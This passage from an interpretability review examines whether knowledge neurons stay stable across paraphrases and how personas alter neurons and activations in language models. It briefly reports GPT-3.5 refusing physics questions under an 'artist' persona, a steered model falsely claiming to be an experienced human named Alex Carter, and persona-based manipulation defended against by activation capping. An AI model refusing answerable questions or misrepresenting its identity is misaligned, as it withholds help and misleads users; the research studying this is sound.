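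To make sure the result didn't depend on one attribution method, they used three. The method from Dai and colleagues starts from an activation of zero. The other two, one by Joseph Enguehard and one from *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), start from a text in which filler tokens replace words.

If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neurons that the search selects under wording $i$, the consistency score of a fact with $k$ wordings is

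$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons that appear in at least two of the sets}}{\text{number of neurons in } \mathcal{N}_1 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k}$$

Suppose three wordings select neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. The union has six neurons, and two of them (1 and 2) appear in at least two sets, so the score is 1/3. A stricter version would count only neuron 2, which appears in all three sets, and give 1/6. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version to reduce the influence of localisation errors. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 0.1.

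| Model | Facts that all three methods class as inconsistent | Average score of inconsistent facts | Average score of consistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The two columns of averages are for Dai and colleagues' method, but the other methods gave similar values. With a second threshold, which an algorithm chose to best separate high scores from low ones, the shares were 53, 70 and 70 per cent.

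The threshold determines how many facts count as inconsistent, and these numbers don't show that there are two distinct kinds of fact. Chen and colleagues report a very large and statistically significant difference in score between the two groups, but splitting any collection of facts by score produces two groups whose scores differ. Even the "consistent" facts are not very consistent. In LLaMA3-8b, a score of 0.16 means that about five in six of a fact's neurons appeared under only one wording. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and take it as further support for their view that a fixed set of neurons is the exception.

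### How much of this is noise?

A low score can also arise when the fact has a perfectly stable set of neurons but the search is imprecise. As an invented example, suppose that the search finds the same five neurons under every wording and also picks up five stray ones, different each time. With $s$ stable neurons, $f$ stray ones per wording and $k$ wordings, the score is

$$\text{CS} = \frac{s}{s + kf}$$

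For nine wordings, roughly the ParaRel average, this is 5/50, or 0.10, right at the threshold. It would be 0.25 for three wordings and 1/3 for two. So the score depends on the number of wordings as well as on the model.

Running a search twice on equivalent data shows how noisy it is. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for models that rate texts, searching for the most important connections between components separately in two halves of the examples for the same task. In Gemma-3-12B, the two results overlapped by 22.4 per cent for one task and 25.6 per cent for another, compared with 0.5 to 6.8 per cent for random connections. Connections are not neurons, so these numbers can't serve as a ceiling for the consistency score, but they show that a method can find an overlap of only about a quarter even when nothing relevant has changed.

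Attribution can also err in the opposite direction, by selecting neurons that matter for almost any prompt. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to one layer of a model on 20 prompts, with answers as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter". Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting a prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas Dai and colleagues had found that it fell. *Darkness Visible* explains this by saying that these neurons push the model towards function words, and that the facts arrive through attention. Twenty prompts and one layer are too few to overturn the earlier result, but neurons like these would raise a consistency score even though they are unrelated to the fact. A study therefore needs to compare the score for several wordings of one fact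 with the score for the same number of prompts about different facts.

The score also inherits the weakness of any overlap measure with a hard cut-off. Niu and colleagues had a measure that needs no cut-off. They scaled each prompt's list of attribution scores to length one, put the $n$ lists side by side in a matrix, and computed

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value. This equals 1 if all the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are all unrelated. For several ParaRel relations in BERT, the values lay between about 0.37 and 0.68. The model and the measure both differ from those of Chen and colleagues, and all-purpose neurons could account for part of the similarity. Still, this is a long way from a picture in which each wording has its own neurons.

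### Erasing the neurons

The more informative experiments intervene on the model. Chen and colleagues erased a fact by setting the weights of its knowledge neurons to zero, and then scored the share of questions the model answered wrongly. They erased either the neurons for one wording or those for all wordings. They also tried a third set, made up of neurons that score high on average and vary little. For this they computed, for each neuron,

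$$0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the neuron's scores across the wordings, and kept neurons that reached at least 0.3 times the highest value. The results for LLaMA3-8b were as follows. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means general damage.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
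|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | one wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | one wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | all wordings' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | all wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | steady ones | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

The contrast between the first two rows is the paper's best evidence. For consistent facts, erasing one wording's neurons harmed answers to the other wordings as much as answers to the original. For inconsistent facts, it harmed answers to the original about as often but barely affected answers to the others. Neurons with no effect on the answer could not produce this pattern.

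But the attribution method selects neurons because they affect the answer to one sentence. Some of them may handle the sentence's phrasing, such as "has its capital in", and have nothing to do with Ireland. Ruling this out would require asking about other countries in the same words after the erasure. It is reassuring that a high share of answers to unrelated questions did not change, but those questions may not have used the same phrasing.

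The other columns weaken the case that each wording has its own set of neurons. LLaMA3-8b still answered a wording correctly about two thirds of the time after that wording's own neurons were erased. Erasing the neurons for all wordings more than doubled perplexity, but 60 per cent of the answers to the other wordings were still correct. Most of what the model needs to recall these facts must therefore lie outside the selected neurons, perhaps in attention heads or in many neurons that each fall below the cut-off.

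The last row suggests a middle position between each fact having one fixed set of neurons and each wording having its own. The effect of erasing the steady neurons of inconsistent facts carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30, the same as for consistent facts, and the erasure did little general damage. So these facts have neurons that matter under many wordings, which can be found by averaging over wordings but are mostly missed when searching under a single one.

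The scores also show that the neurons can change without the answer changing. A score of 0.04 means that the model still answered 96 per cent of the other wordings correctly, so it reliably gets these facts right however the question is worded.

### Do the neurons belong to the question?

Chen and colleagues drew two conclusions, which they call query localization. The first is that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. They tested this by suppressing or strengthening neurons while the model answered one wording of a question. That wording's own neurons had a large effect on the answer's probability for both consistent and inconsistent facts. For inconsistent facts, neurons from the other wordings had much less effect, especially those that all the other wordings shared.

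That last comparison is nearly circular. Inconsistent facts are defined as those whose wordings share few or no neurons, so suppressing the shared neurons can't do much. Suppressing all the other wordings' neurons together is a fairer test because that set is large, and this also had a weaker effect than suppressing the wording's own neurons. This supports some dependence on wording, though the same reservation about neurons that handle phrasing applies.

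The second conclusion is that attention selects which neurons the model uses. Chen and colleagues use the term "knowledge synapses" for token positions that receive a lot of attention from a given head. Suppressing attention to these positions lowered the probability of the answer and the activations of the knowledge neurons for the wording used. Knowledge neurons for other wordings and random neurons changed little. Strengthening the attention had a smaller effect on the answer.

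Attention is bound to influence the neurons that come after it, and the intervention was very broad. A position counted as a synapse if it received more than 0.3 times the average attention. Positions below this cut-off can hold at most 30 per cent of all attention, so the synapses receive at least 70 per cent. Suppressing that much attention shows that the neurons need input from it. To show that attention determines which of two sets of neurons the model uses, researchers would need a more specific test, such as copying the attention pattern from one wording into another and checking whether the first wording's neurons replace the second's.

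### Redundant neurons

A rival reading is that a fact has several sets of neurons, each of which can express it. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* called these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, gave a definition. If $\mathcal{B}_1, \dots, \mathcal{B}_s$ are the sets and $\mathcal{D}$ is all of them together, then for every $i$

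$$P(\mathcal{D}) \approx P(\mathcal{B}_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\emptyset) \ll P(\mathcal{B}_i)$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right answer when only the sets in brackets are active. Any one set is enough, but the model can't do without all of them.

To find such sets, they grouped knowledge neurons by the strength of the weights between them and kept the groups that expressed the fact well on their own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the answer's probability by 9.3 per cent on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6 per cent. For facts with two sets, suppressing one lowered it by 7.9 per cent and suppressing both lowered it by 53 per cent. If the two sets simply added their contributions, suppressing one would have lowered it by about 26 per cent, so the remaining set seems to make up for much of the loss. The sets fit the definition only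 partly, because the answer kept almost half its probability when all of them were suppressed. The pairs of neurons found by the earlier paper's method did much worse on this test, as suppressing all of them lowered the probability by only 0.9 per cent.

Redundancy can explain why erasure for one wording doesn't carry over to another. If one wording mainly engages set A and another mainly engages set B, the model can still answer the second after A is erased. The two readings differ on whether it should still answer the first, which depends on whether B can take over from A. LLaMA3-8b failed on the first wording about a third of the time, which suggests a mixture. Redundancy may also help the model handle changes in wording. When *Cracking Factual Knowledge* added, removed or replaced tokens in a question, suppressing the redundant neurons hurt the model's answers more than suppressing random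 ones did.

Niu and colleagues' view that these neurons hold word patterns suggests a third explanation. A reworded question contains different words, so it should engage partly different neurons even if the model's knowledge of the fact, wherever it is stored, stays the same. The erasure results can't distinguish this explanation from query localization.

### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use other methods, and most find that some components stay the same across wordings while others vary. *Query Circuits* (2025) searched for the connections that explain a model's answer under several paraphrases of the same query. The results varied, but for one randomly chosen query, with a limit of 500 connections, 66 appeared every time. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the top neurons for the same kinds of sum in symbols, code and word problems. The overlap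 between the three was highest with about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as more were included. By chance alone it would have risen, so the strongest neurons are shared and the weaker ones depend more on the form of the question.

The clearest case of stability concerns the subject of a question. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, across many prompts about it. They standardised each neuron's activation at the entity's last token and ranked neurons by

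$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of 200 entities. The top neuron for Obama stayed the same under most misspellings and rephrasings of the name. Results were similarly stable for acronyms of the FBI and for Paris in several languages.

These neurons also affect answers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12 per cent of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6 per cent. The effect was similarly specific for 131 of the 200 entities. Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in the question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. In cases the model could normally answer, the right answer was then among its top five tokens 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when they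 activated another entity's neuron. Multiplying by −3 is a much harsher intervention than setting a neuron to zero. The evidence was also weaker in the other six models.

This fits the order of steps in factual recall. Early layers recognise the subject, and rewording the question about its capital need not change that step. The attribution studies mostly pick out neurons in later layers, where the wording of the relation has already affected the model's processing.

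Changing the format of a question goes further than rephrasing it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models on the same facts in several formats, including open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple-choice questions and statements to verify. For each fact and format, they trained a mask that selects a small set of neurons and attention heads. Removing the set should make the model fail on that fact in that format, and copying the set's activations into a run without the subject's name should restore the answer. Neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

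Each mask was trained on five wordings and tested on two new ones. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format, and by at most 8 per cent elsewhere. Copying them recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. So a set of components can carry over to new wordings and still be specific to one format. The set can't consist only of neurons that handle phrasing, because removing it had little effect on other facts in the same format.

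However, the training rewarded masks for leaving other formats alone, so it would have avoided components that several formats share. The experiment shows that format-specific components exist, but not how much the formats have in common. Elhelo and colleagues found separate evidence in the training history of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9 per cent of the cases they could test, the model could already answer a question about a fact in one format but not yet in another that it had otherwise learned to handle. Some of these formats also set a different task. For example, "Is Dublin the capital of Ireland?" supplies the answer, and the model has to judge whether it is true.

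### Nonsense prompts and other languages

Kervadec and colleagues' OPT experiment tested an extreme form of rewording and found little overlap between the neurons used for human and machine-generated prompts. Some of the machine-generated prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a search algorithm to make the model give the right answer, such as "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]" for the continent on which a place lies. Others were optimised vectors that correspond to no words. In OPT-1.3b, human prompts were 28.8 per cent accurate, the strings 46.1 per cent and the vectors 58 per cent.

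Kervadec and colleagues also found that, in OPT-1.3b, pairs of human prompts with more overlap gave the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was only 0.13 between human prompts and token strings, and about zero between human prompts and vectors, pairs that have no wording in common. Prompts with similar wording tend to have both similar activations and similar answers, which may explain the 0.60 correlation even if the shared neurons don't cause the answers to agree.

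Translation also replaces nearly all the words but keeps the meaning. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote over 170,000 queries for 7,849 facts in seven languages, including Finnish, Korean and Chinese, with several wordings per language. They looked for neurons with high and steady attribution scores, first across the wordings in each language and then across languages. They found such neurons in mGPT, LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and mBERT, and a large share were in the last few layers. When they used only one wording per language, manipulating the selected neurons had 13.5 to 17.5 per cent less effect, which again suggests that a single wording gives a noisy result.

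Differences in method explain most of why a fact has neurons in common across seven languages but not across a few English sentences. A score that rewards steadiness will select the steadiest neurons, and only an intervention can show whether they matter. Cao and colleagues erased the selected neurons in LLaMA3 and report an average success score of 68.2 per cent across languages, against 40.9 per cent for the same number of random neurons. But only about 10 per cent of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. An edit this destructive is weak evidence that the neurons hold one particular fact, although they clearly matter more than random ones.

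### Consequences for editing facts

Developers sometimes want to correct a single fact without retraining the model, but the dependence on wording makes this difficult. A widely used method, ROME, rewrites the weights of a feed-forward block in one layer. Developers can choose that layer by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's tokens and then restores the original vectors layer by layer to see where the right answer returns. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the chosen layer changes with the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for a third sentence. These are single examples, and the results clustered in one region of the model.

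ROME can succeed almost every time on the sentence it edits and still fail on close equivalents. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit to make the model name Rome as Canada's capital, it still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa".

Edits carry over to other wordings better when the neurons are selected using several wordings. Chen and colleagues edited 100 facts in a row in LLaMA3-8b. The edits scored 0.41 on other wordings when the team chose neurons that were steady across wordings and 0.08 when it chose neurons for a single wording, though both scores varied a lot between runs. Results from Elhelo and colleagues suggest that the wordings should also cover different formats, since an edit that works for open questions may leave the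 multiple-choice answer unchanged.

### What to use as a paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase baseline has to use the same measure and the same rule for selecting neurons as the comparison it is used for. Two human wordings can share half of their active neurons but hardly any of the neurons that an attribution method selects. The number of prompts also affects the score. In the invented example with five stable and five stray neurons, two prompts have an overlap of 1/3, but nine have a consistency score of 0.10. Anyone who compared a persona's overlap of 1/3 with a published consistency score of 0.10 would conclude that personas change the neurons less than rewording does, even if the two effects were the same.

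It also matters which part of the prompt the baseline rewords. Adding a persona doesn't change the question's tokens, so the closest baseline rewords the persona itself, for example from "You are a scientist" to "You work as a scientist". Rewording the question instead tests whether a persona's effect is stable. A study can do both by running every persona with every wording. It can then compare the average distance between personas under the same wording with the average distance between wordings under the same persona. Averaging each neuron's importance over the wordings before comparing personas should also remove much of the noise, as it did in the erasure experiments.

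Rewording a question can give too low a baseline for changes in activations if every wording begins with the subject. "Ireland has its capital in" and "Ireland's capital is" both begin with "Ireland", so every activation at that token is identical in the two runs. A persona placed before the question changes those activations. A study that averages over all tokens will therefore overstate the persona's effect relative to rewording, unless some of its wordings also differ before the subject.

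## Does giving the model a persona change the neurons?

Unlike rewording, adding a persona leaves the question unchanged. Developers often use personas. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, the instructions that an application gives a model before the user writes anything. More than 90 per cent of them assigned a role or identity. Developers who write a prompt like "You are a physicist" often hope that the model will draw on its knowledge of physics. Kang, Yu and Kim's study of occupational personas looked for signs of this in individual neurons.

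### Eighteen personas and three science exams

Kang and colleagues compared personas that name a profession, such as "a scientist", with personas that name a personality, such as "a scientific person". The two phrases look alike, so if the model treated them differently, the wording alone would not explain it. Most of the personality personas came from the psychologist J. L. Holland, who sorted people into six occupational types: realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. Each type appeared once as a brief label and once with a long description from Holland's book. With five professions and the scientific person, this made 18 personas.

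Kang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, using the sections on college biology (144 questions), chemistry (100) and physics (102). They gave the model each persona through three instructions. In one, they told the model that it was the persona and should mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. In another, they told it to adopt the identity and keep strictly to it. They ran each instruction with three random seeds, so every accuracy figure for a persona is an average of nine runs.

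They computed the importance of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the whole input, including the persona. They compared the lists of importance scores by Euclidean distance and compared layers by the log ratio of total importance.

The no-persona condition differed more from every persona than the personas differed from each other, and it differed most from "artist". "Scientist" and "scientific person" differed only slightly from each other. In the early layers, total importance was lower with a persona than without one. In later layers, the conditions diverged, most clearly in the last layer.

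Kang and colleagues suggest that a persona may make the input less ambiguous, leaving the early layers less to process, and that the persona may influence reasoning and recall more than basic language processing. Both suggestions are tentative, and there are simpler explanations.

### Added text or a different character?

Prompts that use the same instruction with different brief personas differ by only a word or two, while the no-persona prompt lacks the whole instruction. The largest distances are therefore between the prompts whose wording differs most.

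Some geometry makes clear what the pattern implies. Suppose that every persona moves the list of importances by the same distance $d$ from the no-persona condition. Suppose also that a share $s$ of the squared movement is common to all personas and that the rest points in unrelated directions. The distance between two personas is then

$$d\sqrt{2(1-s)}$$

which is smaller than $d$ whenever $s$ is above 1/2. So if no persona is the odd one out, more than half of the squared movement is common to all the personas. The common part could come from playing a character, but it could equally come from reading two more sentences.

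The "artist" and "scientist" personas used the same instructions, so added text alone can't explain why "artist" diverged more. But the artist persona also changes how the model starts its answer. Llama-3-8B used a phrase such as "As an artist" in 64 to 78 per cent of its answers, depending on the subject, compared with 19 to 43 per cent for "scientist" and 4 to 14 per cent for "scientific person". The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so the divergence there may have more to do with these openings than with physics. "Biologist" would be a useful comparison, because it produced such phrases about as often as "artist" (65 to 77 per cent) but is relevant to one of the three subjects.

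The fall in the early layers is also hard to interpret. If the score is a norm over all tokens, as Zhao and colleagues define it, the persona's tokens can only add to it, so it could fall only if activations at the question's tokens shrank by more than that. If the score is an average over tokens, it could fall just because an instruction in plain English activates these neurons less than a chemistry question does.

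Kang and colleagues did not report a paraphrase baseline, such as the distance between "scientist" in two different instructions, although they ran each persona in three. They also did not switch off any neurons to test whether the changes affected the answers. A cleaner design keeps the system prompt fixed and swaps only the identity. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this with identities that differ by a single token, and copies activations between them to test for causal effects.

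### Accuracy hardly changed where the neurons were visible

The accuracy figures make it even harder to link the distances to knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, in the last column, the percentage of physics questions that GPT-3.5 declined to answer.

| Persona | Llama-3-8B, biology | Llama-3-8B, physics | GPT-3.5, biology | GPT-3.5, physics | GPT-3.5, physics: no answer |
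|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 48.4 | 73.6 | 54.3 | – |
| Scientific person | 73.8 | 47.6 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 0.5 |
| Scientist | 72.5 | 50.2 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 0.8 |
| Biologist | 75.3 | 46.7 | 74.3 | 40.2 | 22.4 |
| Chemist | 74.9 | 49.5 | 72.1 | 42.5 | 4.0 |
| Physicist | 75.1 | 49.0 | 71.8 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| Artist | 72.8 | 44.1 | 58.6 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

In Llama-3-8B, the "artist" persona caused the largest internal change but scored half a point higher in biology than no persona, a difference of less than one question. In physics it scored 4.3 points lower, or about four questions out of 102. Scores in each condition varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The physics result may be real, but with 18 personas and three subjects, some gaps of that size will occur by chance. There is also little sign that a persona brings out matching knowledge. The biologist persona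 did well in biology, but the physicist and chemist personas did almost as well.

The steep falls for "artist" are in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, so nobody outside the company can examine its neurons. Many of its wrong answers were refusals, in which the model wrote that an artist lacked the expertise to answer. On the questions it did answer, the artist persona scored about 47 per cent in physics and 70 per cent in biology. Refusals account for most of the fall, provided that the refused questions were no harder than the others. They don't explain all the losses, because the chemist persona lost 12 points in physics while refusing only 4 per cent of the questions.

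In the newer GPT-4o mini, refusals almost disappeared, and the "artist" persona lowered scores by 2.6 points in biology and 4.7 in physics. All 18 personas, including the physicist, scored below the no-persona condition in both subjects, so simply having a persona instruction seems to lower scores slightly.

Llama-3-70B would have been the most interesting model to look inside, because its weights are public and all six of Holland's long descriptions lowered its biology score by 18 to 25 points with hardly any refusals. Even the investigative type, which should suit science, lowered the score from 71.5 to 52.2 per cent. However, Kang and colleagues ran the model with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which had probably already damaged it, since it scored below the 8B model without a persona.

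### The distance from the default Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) surveyed many more personas. It also found a strong common component, and suggests what it might be. The team had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They combined five system prompts per role with 240 questions meant to bring out character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. An AI judge checked which answers were in role. The team then averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all tokens in those answers, which gave one vector per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only partly.

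Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction had characters such as bard, ghost and hermit at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along this direction were very similar in the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The vector for the model's default behaviour, the helpful Assistant, was close to the consultant end, at a distance of about 3 per cent of the range. On the next nine directions, its distance from the nearest end was 27 to 50 per cent of the range.

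Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis at each layer as the average activation in default mode minus the average over all fully played roles:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{default}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{roles}}$$

Four of the five default conditions also had a system prompt, such as "Respond as yourself", so the axis is much less likely than Kang and colleagues' distances to reflect the mere presence of an instruction.

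"Artist" may therefore lie further from the no-persona condition than "scientist" because an artist is less like the default Assistant, rather than because of its distance from science. In Gemma, "researcher" and "analyst" were among the roles closest to the Assistant, and "bohemian" and "romantic" were among the furthest from it. If so, a consultant persona with no scientific training should be close to the no-persona condition even on chemistry questions.

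The axis has a clear effect on how models present themselves. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the Assistant's end, Qwen, prompted as a debugger, called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Evidence on factual recall is indirect. They also tried capping, which changes the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ only when its component along the axis drops below a threshold $\tau$ (here $\mathbf{v}$ has length one):

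$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\; 0)$$

With the best settings, this cut harmful answers to persona-based manipulation by nearly 60 per cent and left scores on four benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU Pro, largely unchanged. So the models can evidently answer factual questions while staying near the Assistant's usual place on the axis. The test didn't measure how their factual answers change when a persona moves them away from it. The persona directions also accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers.

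### Common to all roles, or specific to one

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured directly how much roles have in common. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B six occupational roles, two of which, a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a professor of corporate law, were designed to be hard to tell apart. The models answered the same 90 questions in each role. For each question, the team subtracted the activation under the model's default prompt from the activation under the role prompt, then averaged these differences over the answers that an AI judge found sufficiently in role.

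All six roles shared one direction, which accounted for between 36 and 84 per cent of the squared length of each role's vector. This is roughly the share $s$ in the formula above. The team ruled out answer length and the format instruction as explanations. In Qwen, though, the role prompt also replaces a standard line that states the model's identity, and part of the vector may reflect the removal of that line.

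The rest of the vector is specific to the role. When the team extracted the same role's vector thirty times at normal sampling temperature, the results had average cosine similarities above 0.9. But the vectors for the lawyer and the law professor had a similarity of about 0.8 in Llama and 0.60 to 0.66 in Qwen. When the team added a role's whole vector to Qwen's residual stream, without mentioning the role in the prompt, the share of answers fully in role rose by 22.8 percentage points. Adding only the role-specific part raised it by 16.9 points, and adding only the shared part raised it by 4.4, although the team added the two parts at different sizes.

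Llama's vectors were about as stable, but adding them had little effect. The gain was 7.0 points when the model always chose the most probable token, and at higher temperatures the team could not distinguish it from zero. A persona can thus leave a distinct and repeatable trace in the activations that does little to produce the behaviour on its own. In all these results, the judge scored how recognisably the model played its role and did not score whether its answers were correct.

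In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the default Assistant with four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with stories that the model wrote about other characters. Repeating the same prompt tests for sampling noise, but not for the effect of wording. To check wording for features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, they replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as", and kept a feature only if it was still active in at least 40 per cent of the samples.

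Among the features that passed all the filters, the Assistant and the personas shared 30 at layer 9, 44 at layer 17 and 24 at layer 22, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. A persona seems to modify the Assistant more than replace it. These numbers understate what the settings share, because one filter removed features that were about equally common everywhere. The conversations were emotional, and the features mainly affected tone, identity and vocabulary, so this evidence, like that for the roles above, is about style and traits.

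### Neurons for personality traits

The residual stream and its features show that personas differ, but not which neurons are responsible. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, searched for neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by asking the same questions under opposite personality prompts, such as extraverted and introverted. For each neuron, they computed the share of answer tokens at which it was active under each prompt, $P^+$ and $P^-$, and selected it if

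$$|P^+ - P^-| > 0.10$$

Since both prompts contain a persona, this comparison should cancel out most of the effect of simply adding one.

When the search was repeated for 30 topics, the selected neurons varied with the topic. After principal component analysis, the largest distance between two topics for the same trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. The prompt apparently doesn't switch on a fixed set of extraversion neurons regardless of the question. However, the comparison used how often the selected neurons were active, which depends on the topic even without a persona. The size of the variation therefore doesn't show how much the persona's effect changes between topics.

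Some neurons will also pass the 10 per cent threshold only because extraverted and introverted answers contain different words. But Wei and colleagues also increased the activations of the neurons for the desired trait, giving most weight to those from similar topics, and switched off certain neurons for the opposite trait. AI judges gave the resulting answers an average personality score of 9.59 out of 10, compared with 8.39 for a simple personality prompt and 9.43 for a more elaborate one. These neurons can therefore control the personality a model expresses. The questions were about behaviour in everyday situations and had no right answer to recall.

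The neurons may also be reacting to a change that starts in the attention heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B had an outsized influence on persona expression, and that steering with them strengthened the traits. This fits the architecture, because only attention can carry information from the persona's text to later tokens. Personality and general knowledge also seem partly separable. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), cutting a model down to the part that serves one persona lowered benchmark scores by at most 1.6 per cent.

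### Early, middle or late layers

Kang and colleagues saw the clearest divergence in the last layer, while Wei and colleagues found the most persona neurons in the middle layers. Results from other studies differ in the same way, often because the studies used different measures.

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and two other models statements that a person with a given trait or belief would or would not make, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", rather than asking the models to play a persona. They recorded the residual stream at the last token and report large differences between the two kinds of statement only in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama-3-8B, the distance between matching and non-matching statements rose from 0.40 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31.

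Most of that increase probably reflects scale. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors, and all the distances between them, tend to grow with depth. Cintas and colleagues also report the silhouette score, which ignores overall scale because it compares the distances between two groups with the distances within them. It rose from 0.50 to 0.79, out of a maximum of 1. The statements were therefore fairly distinct from the start, presumably because they use different words, and became more distinct.

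They also looked at which of the 4,096 entries in the last layer's vector helped identify each persona. All five ethical positions shared 17.6 per cent of the entries, compared with 9.4 per cent for four political views and 7.6 per cent for five personality traits. These are entries of the residual stream, not neurons, and they concern beliefs and traits in the text that the model reads.

*DPN-LE* (2026) examined feed-forward activations in Qwen2.5-7B and found that high and low levels of extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism separate clearly from halfway through the network (layer 14) onwards. This fits the results of Danilov and colleagues, who found 2 features for concepts such as dogs or teaching at layer 9, 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22. Apart from the early fall in total importance that Kang and colleagues report, the studies agree fairly well that a persona's content becomes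 distinct around the middle of the network and stays distinct to the end.

### Expert personas on factual questions

Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, took internal measurements of models and also tested them on questions with right answers, from MMLU and the related MMLU-Redux. They told the models to answer as experts. Llama3-8B's score rose from 61.1 to 61.8 per cent on MMLU but fell from 53.9 to 52.4 on MMLU-Redux. It improved in 27 MMLU subjects and got worse in 23. The much larger Qwen3-32B gained 1.5 points on MMLU and 1.8 on MMLU-Redux.

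Zhuang and colleagues converted the vector at the last token into next-token probabilities at every layer of the smaller Qwen3 models and computed the entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. The persona made almost no difference to the entropy in the first 16 layers. In layers 20 to 35, it changed the entropy substantially in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but hardly at all in Qwen3-14B. The researchers interpret these changes as a sign that the smaller models misunderstand the persona.

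The entropy in the early layers may mean little in either condition, because the vectors there are not yet in a form that the output step can decode. The later swings are more interesting, but overall accuracy on the same questions hardly changed in the two models that had them, from 75.6 to 75.4 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 76.4 to 76.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B, which had almost no swings, gained 1.2 points. Gains in some subjects may have cancelled out losses in others. Zhuang and colleagues plotted the shift in Qwen3-8B's internal vectors for three subjects, and it was easy to see where the persona had helped or hurt accuracy most and negligible where accuracy had stayed the same. However, they chose those subjects because of their accuracy results, so the plot can only illustrate this pattern, not establish it.

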